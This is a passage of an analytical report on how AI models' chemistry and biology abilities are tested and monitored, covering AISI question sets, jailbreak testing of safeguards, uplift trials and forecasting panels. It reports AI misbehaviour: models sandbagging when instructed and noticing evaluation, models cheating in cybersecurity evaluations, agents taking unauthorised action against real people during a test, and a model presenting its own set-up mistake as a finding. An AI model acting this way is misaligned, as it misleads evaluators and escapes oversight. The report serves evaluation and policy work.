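The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, runs AI models and scores their output, whereas RAND rated biological tools mostly from written descriptions. AISI focuses on general-purpose models. Its work is monitoring in the strict sense because it has repeated its chemistry and biology tests on successive new models since November 2023.

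AISI worked for two years before publishing the trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The report draws on research into more than 30 leading systems and also covers cybersecurity, persuasion and the ability to work without supervision. It does not name the models or their makers, so readers can see how fast the best available model improved, but not who built it or whether a particular company is falling behind on safety.

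### The questions and the experts

AISI has written private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge.

Each model tries each question ten times. AISI records the share of successful answers for each question and averages these shares to get the model's score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the square root of the number of questions. For example, if the shares for 280 questions have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4 ÷ √280, or about 2.4 percentage points. Chance could easily explain a gap of two points between two models, but not a gap of 20.

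To get expert baselines, AISI gave the questions to people with PhDs in relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience. They scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The scores are low because AISI deliberately made the questions hard, and perhaps also because the 280 questions span many specialities. A yeast specialist, for example, may know little about viruses. One of AISI's examples of equivalent experience is four years in biosecurity policy, which wouldn't teach someone how to troubleshoot a failed cell culture.

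A model that beats this baseline has therefore done better than a typical expert on a broad exam, though it may still do worse than a yeast specialist on questions about yeast. For misuse, the broad comparison is arguably more relevant because a person with harmful aims would need advice across several specialities and would struggle to recruit an expert in each.

The best models overtook the biology experts in early 2024 and the chemistry experts in the third quarter of that year. AISI wrote that by late 2025 the best models exceeded the expert baseline "by up to 60%".

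### What "up to 60%" means

That phrase could mean that the model beats the biology experts' score of 38% by 60 percentage points, which would give it 98%. It could also mean that the model scores 1.6 times as much as the experts, or about 61%.

AISI's chart sets the experts' score at 1.0 and shows the best biology model at about 1.6, so the model's gain over the experts is relative rather than in percentage points. AISI also reports that the best models score almost 90% higher than experts on troubleshooting questions. The biology experts scored 44% on these questions, so this gain must also be relative, because adding 90 percentage points would put the models above 100%.

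| Reading | Biology questions (experts 38%, gain 60%) | Biology troubleshooting (experts 44%, gain 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 38 + 60 = 98% | 44 + 90 = 134%, which is impossible |
| Relative gain | 38 × 1.6 = 61% | 44 × 1.9 = 84% |

The best model scored about 61% on the biology test, which is 60% higher than the experts' 38% in relative terms. Reading the 60% as percentage points would wrongly suggest a near-perfect score. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the experts, or about 23% (38 × 0.6), so the best score rose from about 23% to 61% in roughly three years.

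Relative gains also make the two sciences hard to compare. A model that scored 61% on both sets would be 60% above the experts in biology but only 27% above them in chemistry, because the chemistry experts scored higher than the biology experts. A perfect score would be 163% above the experts in biology and 108% above them in chemistry. AISI's chart shows biology well ahead, partly because the biology experts scored lower. Publishing the absolute scores alongside the relative ones would fix this problem.

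### Protocols, troubleshooting and photographs

In a second kind of test, models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. A language model marks each protocol from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing and the experiment would fail. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of these carried out in a laboratory to check the marking. The published results cover only one task each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry, so they provide much less evidence than a test with 280 questions.

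AISI also compared virus recovery protocols written by people without a scientific background who used AI with those written by a group who had only the internet. The AI users had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the AI group's success rate would be about 54%, with a range of 41% to 66% across the interval. The participants only wrote plans, and randomised laboratory trials are needed to show whether novices can carry them out.

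The troubleshooting questions, which describe something that has gone wrong and ask what to do, come closer to testing the tacit skill that makes experiments hard. A model first beat the experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every leading model that AISI tested did. In AISI's internal studies, novices who consulted a model more often were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That may be because the advice helped, or because persistent people both ask more questions and make fewer mistakes.

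Another test gives the model a photograph, for instance of bacterial colonies in a dish, and a question like one a novice would ask, because beginners often can't describe what they are looking at. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. Models scored much lower until the second quarter of 2025, when one beat the experts on two of the tasks.

Models did less well when a task had many connected steps. AISI asked them to design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use to carry genes into cells. The best models fetched every DNA sequence correctly from an online database when given the reference numbers. They also got better at working out which sequences they needed. But they could not reliably complete a design, and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order.

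### From a test score to a warning

These tests measure what a model can do when it cooperates. AISI also tests the safeguards that companies add to block dangerous requests. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets round the safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request. They have found one in every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. But AISI found that simple attacks still worked on some other recent models.

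Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can cheaply remove its safeguards. In 2025 AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. In 2026 it put the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months. If the gap in biology is similar, a government that learns of a dangerous skill in a closed model has about half a year before people can download a model with the same skill and no working safeguards. This advance warning is probably the most useful thing a minister can get from repeated testing.

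The later AISI publishes its results, the less warning they give. AISI can brief ministers privately, but universities, journals and DNA suppliers would also have to prepare, and they must wait for publication. AI models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI published that trend in December 2025, and by then open models had probably caught up.

### Results from 2026

AISI said it would publish regular editions, but by late October 2026 it had not announced a second one. Most of the capability results on AISI's blog in 2026 are about cybersecurity, and they show that progress there has sped up. The length of the tasks that models could finish alone had been doubling about every eight months, but by spring 2026 it was doubling every few months.

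The blog's two posts on chemistry and biology appeared on 26 October. In one study, researchers removed dangerous data from the training material of open protein models. This worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training might undo it. In the other, they tested whether coding agents can rebuild a published biological AI tool from limited information. The result would affect the availability scores in RAND's index.

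Neither study extends the trend lines from 2025. AISI has continued to test new models, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists it among the outside bodies that examined Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. But readers now depend largely on developers and newer benchmarks for public figures on scientific skill. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6%, GPT-6 Astra 68.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 64.8%. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. Capsids are protein shells, and gene therapists use them to deliver treatments.

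These results are impressive, but nobody can place them on AISI's charts because they come from different tests and have no comparable expert baseline. AISI could fix this by running its 2023 question sets on the models of late 2026 and publishing two numbers for each.

### When a test runs out

Old question sets eventually become saturated. Epoch AI developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with OpenAI. More than 70 mathematicians wrote hundreds of original research-level problems for it. When Epoch released the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*).

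When AI models saturate a benchmark, anyone who uses it to monitor AI has to choose between keeping a test that no longer shows change and switching to one that can't be compared with the past. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, switched twice within about a week in September 2026. The Turkish news report *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, from TRT Haber, gives the scores. In the first update, the company dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because models had saturated it.

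| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

Fable's score fell 13 points in a week, and it lost its lead, because the test had changed. Readers could see this because Artificial Analysis had scored both models on all three versions of the test. A monitor can do the same deliberately by running the old and new tests together on several models before retiring the old one. The best model scored 61% on AISI's biology questions in 2025, which left room to measure further improvement, but if progress has continued at the earlier rate, much of that room has probably gone.

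METR's measure of task length partly avoids the problem, since tasks can always get longer. But someone has to build the longer tasks and estimate how long an expert would need for each, which gets expensive when the tasks take days.

### Questions seen in training

If a benchmark's questions and answers are in a model's training data, a high score may only show that the model memorized the answers. AISI protects against this by keeping its questions private. Similarly, Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% across its September 2026 updates.

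Memorised answers can't be the main explanation for recent progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped settle long-standing open problems in mathematics before its release, and those problems had no known answers to memorise.

Outsiders can't check the quality of hidden questions, just as they can't check RAND's unpublished ratings. Public questions are often poor. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch, in its latest benchmark reviews, verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed and had too little information to judge four others. AISI could let a few outside scientists inspect a sample of its questions in confidence.

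Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, which runs the EU's hub for AI in science, reviewed about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). Besides leaked questions, they discuss poor documentation, developers who game the results, and tests that don't measure the ability they are named after. They also criticise one-off testing of text-only models, since people increasingly use AI with images and other software. AISI's photograph and plasmid tests partly address that last criticism. The review would be a useful checklist for the Centre's hub if it ever starts to test models regularly.

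### Scores that are too low or too high

A model can also do badly on a test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. If a model hid dangerous skills this way, a company might release it with weak safeguards. AISI found that models can sandbag subtly when instructed to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

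That 2025 search relied on what the models wrote down. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent inside a sealed test environment, and despite precautions the agent worked out AISI's name and who was probably running it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. He also notes that its results on one group of OpenAI's biology tests went down slightly. He doesn't claim that the model sandbagged, and the likeliest explanations are chance or a change in training. But evaluators now have to consider sandbagging, which they hardly had to do two years ago.

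Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. A model that finds a file containing the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, so evaluators have to review what the model did as well as mark its result.

Test conditions also affect the results. Most evaluators limit how much computing a model may use on a task, which keeps costs down and makes repeated tests comparable. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable models seem and how fast the field appears to be advancing. It also admits that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't train them further and doesn't always build the best tools around them, while a determined user might do both. One solution would be to report two scores for each model, one under fixed conditions to show the trend and one under the most favourable conditions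 to show the danger.

Making tests more realistic creates risks. During a routine cybersecurity test in 2026, AI agents under AISI's control took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and has since tightened its security. Something similar could happen in a science test where an agent orders materials or runs a remote laboratory, but not in one that consists only of chemistry questions.

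### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Even a perfect exam would leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing a question, noticing when a result looks odd and deciding what is worth reporting. Epoch AI tested these skills by giving models the sort of work its own staff do and judging the output as it would an employee's.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as planning a research project, analysing data and designing a chart. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. Their work met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. The requirements they missed may also be the hardest to meet. In one pilot experiment, Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was studying could use, and 22% of the runs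 could not return an answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models, although the cause was a mistake in the set-up.

A scientist would recognise that error, and it is worse than a wrong answer in an exam because a fault reported as a discovery can mislead the paper's readers. AISI's troubleshooting questions might not detect it, because their wording reveals that something has gone wrong.

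Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings.

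The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. AISI uses language models to mark its science tests, so if those markers favour answers that sound like their own, AI scores will be too high relative to the experts'. AISI studies how reliable its automatic markers are and calls this a significant focus. Scientists could measure the effect by re-marking a sample of answers from models and experts without knowing which are which.

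Epoch's test also has limits. Its staff do research about AI at a desk, so the results provide little evidence about work at a laboratory bench, and 11 tasks is a small sample. Epoch removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people still have to do, but it is a drawback for monitoring, because a test that drops every task the models master will always show them falling short. If 11 tasks averaged 65%, adding a twelfth with a score of 100% would raise the average to about 68%. The difference is small but would grow with each task removed.

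### How evaluators get access

All of this testing depends on companies agreeing to give AISI access to their models. AISI has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI and partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The companies let it use versions of their models through an online interface, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. AISI can ask a model 280 questions this way, but it often can't train the model further, and a company that disliked the results could withdraw.

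In October 2026 Anthropic went much further with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it knows itself. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four assessors, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

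| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models through an interface, sometimes before release | AISI publishes, and withholds details of its most sensitive tests |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | METR needs no approval; Anthropic may redact limited categories of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission |
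| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | The assessors publish independently; OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's categories include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. This right is valuable because a company that cut an embarrassing finding would risk METR saying so. OpenAI's category of "confidential information" sounds broader, and much of what a company knows about an unreleased model is confidential.

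Publication delays matter more here than in most fields because, at OpenAI's pace of releases in early 2026, an assessment delayed by two months could describe a model people have already stopped using. There can be good reasons to delay, such as giving the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. Computer security researchers usually agree a deadline in advance, then publish whether or not the company has finished the fix.

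Access is distributed a little oddly for science. METR has the best terms, but it specialises in testing how well AI works alone, and the assessment of Anthropic that it lists for October 2026 is about how much AI speeds up AI research. SecureBio, which tests biological skills, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. None of OpenAI's four assessors specialises in chemistry or biology. Anthropic has the same reason for caution as RAND, but it could let SecureBio publish its scores and conclusions freely while keeping the right to remove dangerous technical details, which is roughly how AISI already publishes.

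Six large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed a White House agreement that commits them to independent evaluation but lets them choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, but even an evaluator without shares has a conflict of interest if it wants to be invited back. AISI is less exposed to that pressure because it is a government institute with its own budget, although it too would have little to test if the companies stopped cooperating.

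## Laboratory trials of whether AI helps novices

AISI's question sets test what a model can answer. A beginner who wants to do an experiment also has to describe the problem, notice when the model's advice is wrong, and do the work by hand. Most tests skip these steps, and experts write the questions, often in technical terms that a beginner wouldn't use. Even fairly practical tests don't include laboratory work. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), models plan how to assemble pieces of DNA, but its developers acknowledge that this doesn't directly measure whether models improve laboratory results.

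A randomised controlled trial can measure whether AI helps novices. Researchers recruit people with similar experience, randomly assign some of them to use AI, and give everyone the same tasks and time. If the AI group does much better, AI is the likely reason. Without random assignment, the cause would be unclear, as it is in AISI's laboratory studies.

"Uplift" has several meanings, and some people use it only for dangerous abilities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. The largest trial in a biology laboratory so far tested whether mid-2025 chatbots helped people with almost no laboratory experience complete three laboratory tasks, compared with using the internet without AI.

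### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran this trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. It cost $1.9 million, according to an essay one of the paper's senior authors wrote for METR (2026). The few earlier hands-on studies were small pilots, short, or both.

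The team advertised for participants around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of the 153 who took part, 81% were undergraduates and about half came from biological subjects, so many knew some biology but had little laboratory experience. They earned an hourly wage, and a bonus if they stayed to the end.

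All 153 participants received four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The team blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four people in the internet group later admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

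Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody gave them protocols or technical help, and they had to work out which materials to use. To count as a success, a participant had to complete all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their samples did not.

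After the last session, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach that level. It did this before the analysts knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

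The team had expected many more people to succeed, based on pilot work and simulations.

| Task | Internet group: expected | Internet group: actual | AI group: expected | AI group: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The team's estimate for growing cells was nearly right for the internet group, but the other two tasks were far harder than expected. Outside forecasters also overestimated performance. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the forecasters' median forecast for completing all three tasks was 12% with the internet and 27% with AI.

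These low success rates left the trial with little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Under the team's assumptions, about 14 people in the internet group and 31 in the AI group would have succeeded. Chance rarely produces a gap of 17 people, so about 75 participants per group would have been enough for 90% power.

If AI doubled the odds of success, starting from the actual rate of 6.6%, the AI group's rate would be 12.3%, or nine or ten people instead of five. But chance alone would often move the gap between the groups by three or four people in either direction. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

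The trial would have needed about 440 people per group, almost six times as many as took part, for 90% power to detect a doubling, according to the formula the team used to plan it. If half of the internet group had succeeded, about 150 per group would have been enough. Choosing tasks that more people can finish, or giving participants more time, may therefore be more practical than recruiting hundreds more.

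Recruiting on that scale is possible but laborious. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared an unreleased model against internet access as an aid to non-experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After checking every registration by hand, the researchers had 527 usable teams, which they had to divide among four subjects and three experimental groups.

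### Signs of a smaller effect

The AI group did better at growing cells (69% versus 55%), though the difference could still be due to chance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was 80% versus 63% (P = 0.025). AI users also finished this task about six days earlier. This is the trial's best evidence that AI helped, but the team tested several outcomes without adjusting for their number, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

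The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked within the tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports 16 of 17. Either count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a participant who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few people who got far could put their group ahead at several steps.

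After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks, including a warm-up exercise in measuring liquids and a final task measuring genetic material. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely, at least for the average novice using 2025 models.

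The participants' behaviour may explain why the benefit was small. Those in the AI group sent about 23 messages a day to the models, but 40% never uploaded a picture for analysis. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users lost some confidence in AI, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

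### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One reading of the trial is that the need for tacit skill protects against misuse, because a chatbot can't teach it. SecureBio and RAND researchers tested this by reviewing the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes the DNA task rather differently from the original account.

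The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of these, 12 finished the task, a success rate of 41% at the manual stage. The original records had suggested that 56 people chose the right materials, which put the rate at 21% and made hand skill look like the main obstacle. Many of those 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

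The 41% figure is probably too high for novices in general, since the 29 who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench. But wrong advice clearly mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. Better models could fix the problem of wrong advice even if they taught no manual skill.

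*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial gives this argument some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although students traditionally learn this skill from a mentor.

The 5% and 7% figures do not measure the share of novices who could make a virus from scratch. Active Site made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and keeping the tasks separate. But participants also faced limits that a determined individual might not. They had only eight weeks of half-days, while such a person might keep trying for a year, and they could not study at home or ask a person for help.

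### A large gain on computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger benefit when novices worked only at a computer. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer tasks, many involving programming, and each either used AI or used only the internet throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

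AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the odds ratio. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts 22.2%. The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

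This study also has weaknesses, since the results on the written tests depend on ten people and a few participants found some of the questions online. Still, novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a virology task for which every participant received the most important scientific paper. The internet group scored 58% on it and the AI group 53%, which suggests that much of AI's value on such tasks comes from finding the right information.

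The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. In a computer task, a novice can finish by copying a correct answer from the model. In the laboratory, a correct answer is only the start of several days of work in which one mistake can spoil the result, and participants had to complete three such tasks to succeed. The internet group in Boston also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts to catch up by watching videos and learning from failures.

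Even at the computer, novices using AI did worse than the model alone. On one molecular biology test, they scored 25%, while the best model working alone scored 49%. Low statistical power probably doesn't fully explain the laboratory result, because a 3.5-fold gain would lie outside that trial's confidence interval. Teran regards uplift studies as much more informative than ordinary benchmarks for judging biological risk. That seems right, but a study done on a computer can show only that novices get better answers.

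### Results about last year's models

The main objection to laboratory trials is that they are too slow. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four leading models during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Participants in the AI group got GPT-5 on day 28, so their tools changed during the trial. The results came out six months after the last session, and by late 2026 most developers had replaced the models the participants had used.

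The delay of nearly eight months between the first session and publication is also long compared with how quickly the technology spreads. Based on AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind the most advanced ones, people could probably download open models about as capable as those in the trial by the time it was published.

METR replies that trials can make faster tests more useful, and proposes a new trial about every six months. Evaluators would run the usual benchmarks on each new model and use the latest trial to judge what the scores mean in a laboratory. In 2025 the leading models outscored experts on virology questions, yet they gave novices little measurable help. If another model gets similar scores, a regulator therefore has some reason not to assume that it would help novices much.

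This kind of calibration requires at least a second trial, with better models. The first trial shows that a certain set of scores went with a small benefit, but not how much the benefit grows when scores rise. Active Site does not seem to have published a second trial by early December 2026. Parry and colleagues report that, before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis, forecasters who knew the first result expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. A repeat would show whether correcting the models' mistakes makes more difference than those forecasters expected.

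The cheaper tests also have to distinguish between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are mostly on the hard ones. Evaluators would do best to compare trial results with scores on those hard tasks. They could also run trials more efficiently by testing more models in each one, since most of the costs are fixed and adding a model is fairly cheap once participants are in place.

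METR accepts that the proposal works only when a release is at least partly reversible. If a trial reveals a problem with a closed model, the company can tighten its safeguards. A developer can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded, so for open models the evidence would have to come before release. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because recent filters probably took months to develop.

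### Safety, publication and cooperation

An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved Active Site's plans, participants had safety training, and safety officers supervised the laboratory. The team chose low-risk materials and designed the tasks so that they did not build on one another biologically. This was responsible, but judging the risk from a dangerous virus now means extrapolating from results with a harmless one.

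An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing Zhang and colleagues' paper and authorised it. The researchers published overall results but left out operational details that could help someone cause harm. They argue that hiding the evidence would delay safeguards. Policymakers need the success rates and statistical methods from both studies, which are of little use to an attacker.

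The advisory board had a possible conflict of interest. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it, and the Forum's members include companies whose models the participants used. A finding of large uplift would have been awkward for those companies. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation. The team also registered its plans in advance and released its analysis code, which would make it hard to distort the results without being noticed. Future trials could also give funders no vote on publication.

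Excluding the companies altogether would make the work harder, because outsiders usually need a developer's help to use a model without its safety filters. Active Site thanks staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with design and operations. Trials with the filters on instead measure how much a model helps novices with its safeguards in place. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. Some of them may have had difficulty without showing it, but the result suggests that ordinary safeguards were not much of an obstacle in 2025.

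Finding people to run these trials may be harder than finding money. METR names skilled staff, especially for operations, as the main shortage. Some specialist firms already do related work, such as Signature Science (2026), which designs tests of how much AI models help people with biological and chemical laboratory work. Trials with experts will be harder to run than trials with novices because there are fewer experts to recruit, success is difficult to define in original research, and the work needs closer supervision. They are also important because experts may be able to do more harm than novices with the same advice.

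Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could host such trials. The Hindustan Times reports that one of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will work with it. Two trials a year at Active Site's prices would take only a small part of the lab's £100 million in public money. But the lab would need clear rules on publication from the start, because OpenAI and Anthropic would both fund it and supply the models it tested.

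## Forecasts by expert panels

A laboratory trial can show how much AI helps novices grow cells, but no experiment can measure how much AI raises the chance of an epidemic, which a health ministry also wants to know. Forecasting panels estimate this from trials, test scores and past outbreaks by asking many people for probabilities on precisely worded questions. Organisers can score these answers later, unlike the interviews behind NTI's scans.

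The Forecasting Research Institute has run several such panels on AI. It recruits subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament held by an American intelligence research agency. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitics, and their record on AI is much worse.

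### Writing and scoring a question

"Will AI transform medicine by 2040?" is a poor forecasting question because two honest judges could disagree about the answer. A resolvable question names an event or quantity, a deadline and the evidence that will settle it. The institute has asked, for example, what percentage of sales of recently approved American drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. Even then, one panellist asked whether older statistical techniques would count as AI.

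The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score. The scorer writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts it from the forecast probability and squares the result:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that an AI system will beat a team of virologists on a test by the end of the year, and Ben gives 30%. If it does, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.09. One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, so scorers average over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

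Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Ana believes the chance is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 90% instead, it worsens to 0.25, because the large penalty when she is wrong outweighs the small gain when she is right. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on the institute's own benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A forecaster who assigned 72% to the correct outcome every time would score about the same as the superforecasters, and one who assigned 68% would score about the same as GPT-4.5.

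Panels then combine the individual answers, usually by taking the median. This limits the effect of one extreme answer but can also hide a well-informed minority. If five people put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3%, while the mean is about 4.3%. For questions about quantities, such as a benchmark score, forecasters often give a range as well as a central estimate, and the organisers can average the distributions. The forecasting website Metaculus uses medians for yes-or-no questions and averages for numerical ones.

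### The 2025 study of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, and how various AI abilities would change that likelihood. It published the study in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. More than three-quarters had a doctorate, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

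Participants first gave an unconditional probability. They then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain ability. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Finally, they estimated the risk with safeguards in place.

| What participants were told to assume | Median expert's yearly risk |
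|---|---|
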